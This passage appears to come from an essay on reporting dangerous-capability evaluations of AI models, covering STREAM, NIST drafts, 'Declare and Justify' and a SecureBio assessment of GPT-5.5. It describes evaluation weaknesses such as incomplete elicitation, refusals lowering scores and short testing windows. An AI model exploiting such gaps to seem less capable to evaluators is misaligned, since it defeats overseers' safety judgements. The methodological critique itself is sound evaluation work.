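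STREAM asks for several things that the seven entries above leave out, including the exact model version, how the evaluators graded answers, what they did to draw out the model's full ability, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements over what the results meant.

Its best feature for avoiding overreach is that, for full credit, a report must state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators chose them before running the test. In one example, a score below 60 percent on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, because answering the questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory.

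A report must also state what results would have changed its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues' example is less convincing on this point. In it, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, which include scoring above experts on two benchmarks and raising novices' success by 30 percentage points. A model that raised novices' success by 60 points but met only one other condition would stay at the lower level. The example is there to illustrate a format, not to recommend a rule, but it shows a problem that can arise when a rule counts results from different units equally.

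STREAM also recommends reporting the maximum score alongside the mean, since one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. But the maximum rises with the number of runs even if the model stays the same. Another of STREAM's examples has a mean of 47.3 percent and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If scores were normally distributed, the best of ten runs would average about 60 percent and the best of a hundred about 68. Maximum scores are therefore comparable only between models that had the same number of runs.

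None of the 28 criteria specifically requires a report to give the starting state, the number of independent environments or the number of attempts that the claim covers. That is reasonable for question sets, where these rarely matter, but anyone extending STREAM to cyberattacks should add them. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that a STREAM score measures only the reporting. A badly flawed evaluation can get full marks if the report describes it clearly enough for outsiders to find the flaws.

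### The NIST drafts

In January 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers language models in general, including agents, and runs from defining the objective to reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that it asks evaluators to state what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures this directly or is only a proxy. What evaluators want to measure corresponds to the claimed unit, and what the benchmark measures corresponds to the scored unit. The draft also advises evaluators to report a measure of uncertainty and not to generalise beyond what the benchmark was meant to cover.

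A second NIST document, *New Report*, is relevant to the number of environments, although it discusses question sets. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider class of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the invented record, the 3 in 10 is equivalent to benchmark accuracy, and results from one network can't provide an equivalent of generalized accuracy.

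Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the January draft should require repeated runs, and warns against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability. In Princeton's tests of 14 models, reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

The Princeton researchers are mainly concerned with people who want to rely on an agent. An attacker may need only one success, so dismissing three successes in ten as "unreliable" in a report on dangerous capabilities would mean judging the model by the wrong user's needs.

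There is still little guidance on larger units. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers neither agentic evaluations nor the interpretation of results. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift, and the comment period runs until February 22.

### Declaring assumptions, and what happens if nobody can justify them

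In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. They list three assumptions for existing models: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm, that the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Forecasts about future models rest on seven more, including that there will be a large enough gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability.

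They consider a test task good only if any model that fails it is also unable to do the dangerous task. A bottleneck assessment has to meet the same condition.

These assumptions matter most for claims of safety. The three successes in the invented record don't depend on them, but the upper limit of 65 percent does, because better prompting might raise the rate.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify the assumptions about human misuse, given enough expertise. They see no way at present to justify some of the assumptions about AI systems acting on their own, which may find methods no human would think of. They also propose stopping development of high-risk systems if the justifications are inadequate. Together, these positions would probably halt frontier development now, whatever the test results. Some readers will agree with that conclusion, and others will think it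 shows the standard is too high.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a more flexible standard. Assessors would decide how much evidence to require based on the claim, the severity of a mistake, whether it could be reversed, and the alternatives. A developer could then add safeguards on fairly weak evidence of danger but would need much stronger evidence to remove them. But the standard relies on the assessor's judgement, which a developer in a hurry can influence more easily than a fixed rule. The paper also warns that a completed documentation checklist doesn't establish that the evidence supports the claim, which applies to the seven entries above as much as to STREAM.

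### Reading a published assessment

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, gets several of these things right in its opening summary. It identifies the systems tested as two pre-release checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in development), gives the access dates as April 2 to 9, and states that OpenAI's filter for biological content was off.

It also reports its two kinds of test separately. On written questions, the model beat all the expert scores and was the best, or among the best, of the models compared. SecureBio calls its performance on agent tasks strong but "less conclusive". Many summaries would have merged these results into one verdict of expert-level biology, which would have hidden that the less conclusive results came from the tests closer to real work.

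The written result supports a sentence such as "with the filter off, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored higher than the experts on SecureBio's questions." It doesn't support "GPT-5.5 can do a virologist's job", which is about a role, or "GPT-5.5 would enable a novice to make a virus", which is about uplift to a person. Neither claim follows from a model answering questions alone.

A careful reader would still check three details. The released model may differ from the checkpoints, which is why STREAM calls for an estimate of any difference in capability. Turning off a filter doesn't undo a model's training to refuse, so refusals could have lowered some scores. Eight days is also a short time to get a model's best performance on long agentic tasks, so a weak result on those would be poor evidence of safety.

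The AI Security Institute's report on the Zero Energy network is a better example to follow for a claim about a workflow, because it discloses the configuration error that changed the starting state. Without that disclosure, readers would have taken the 12 successes in 12 runs as evidence about breaking in from outside the network.
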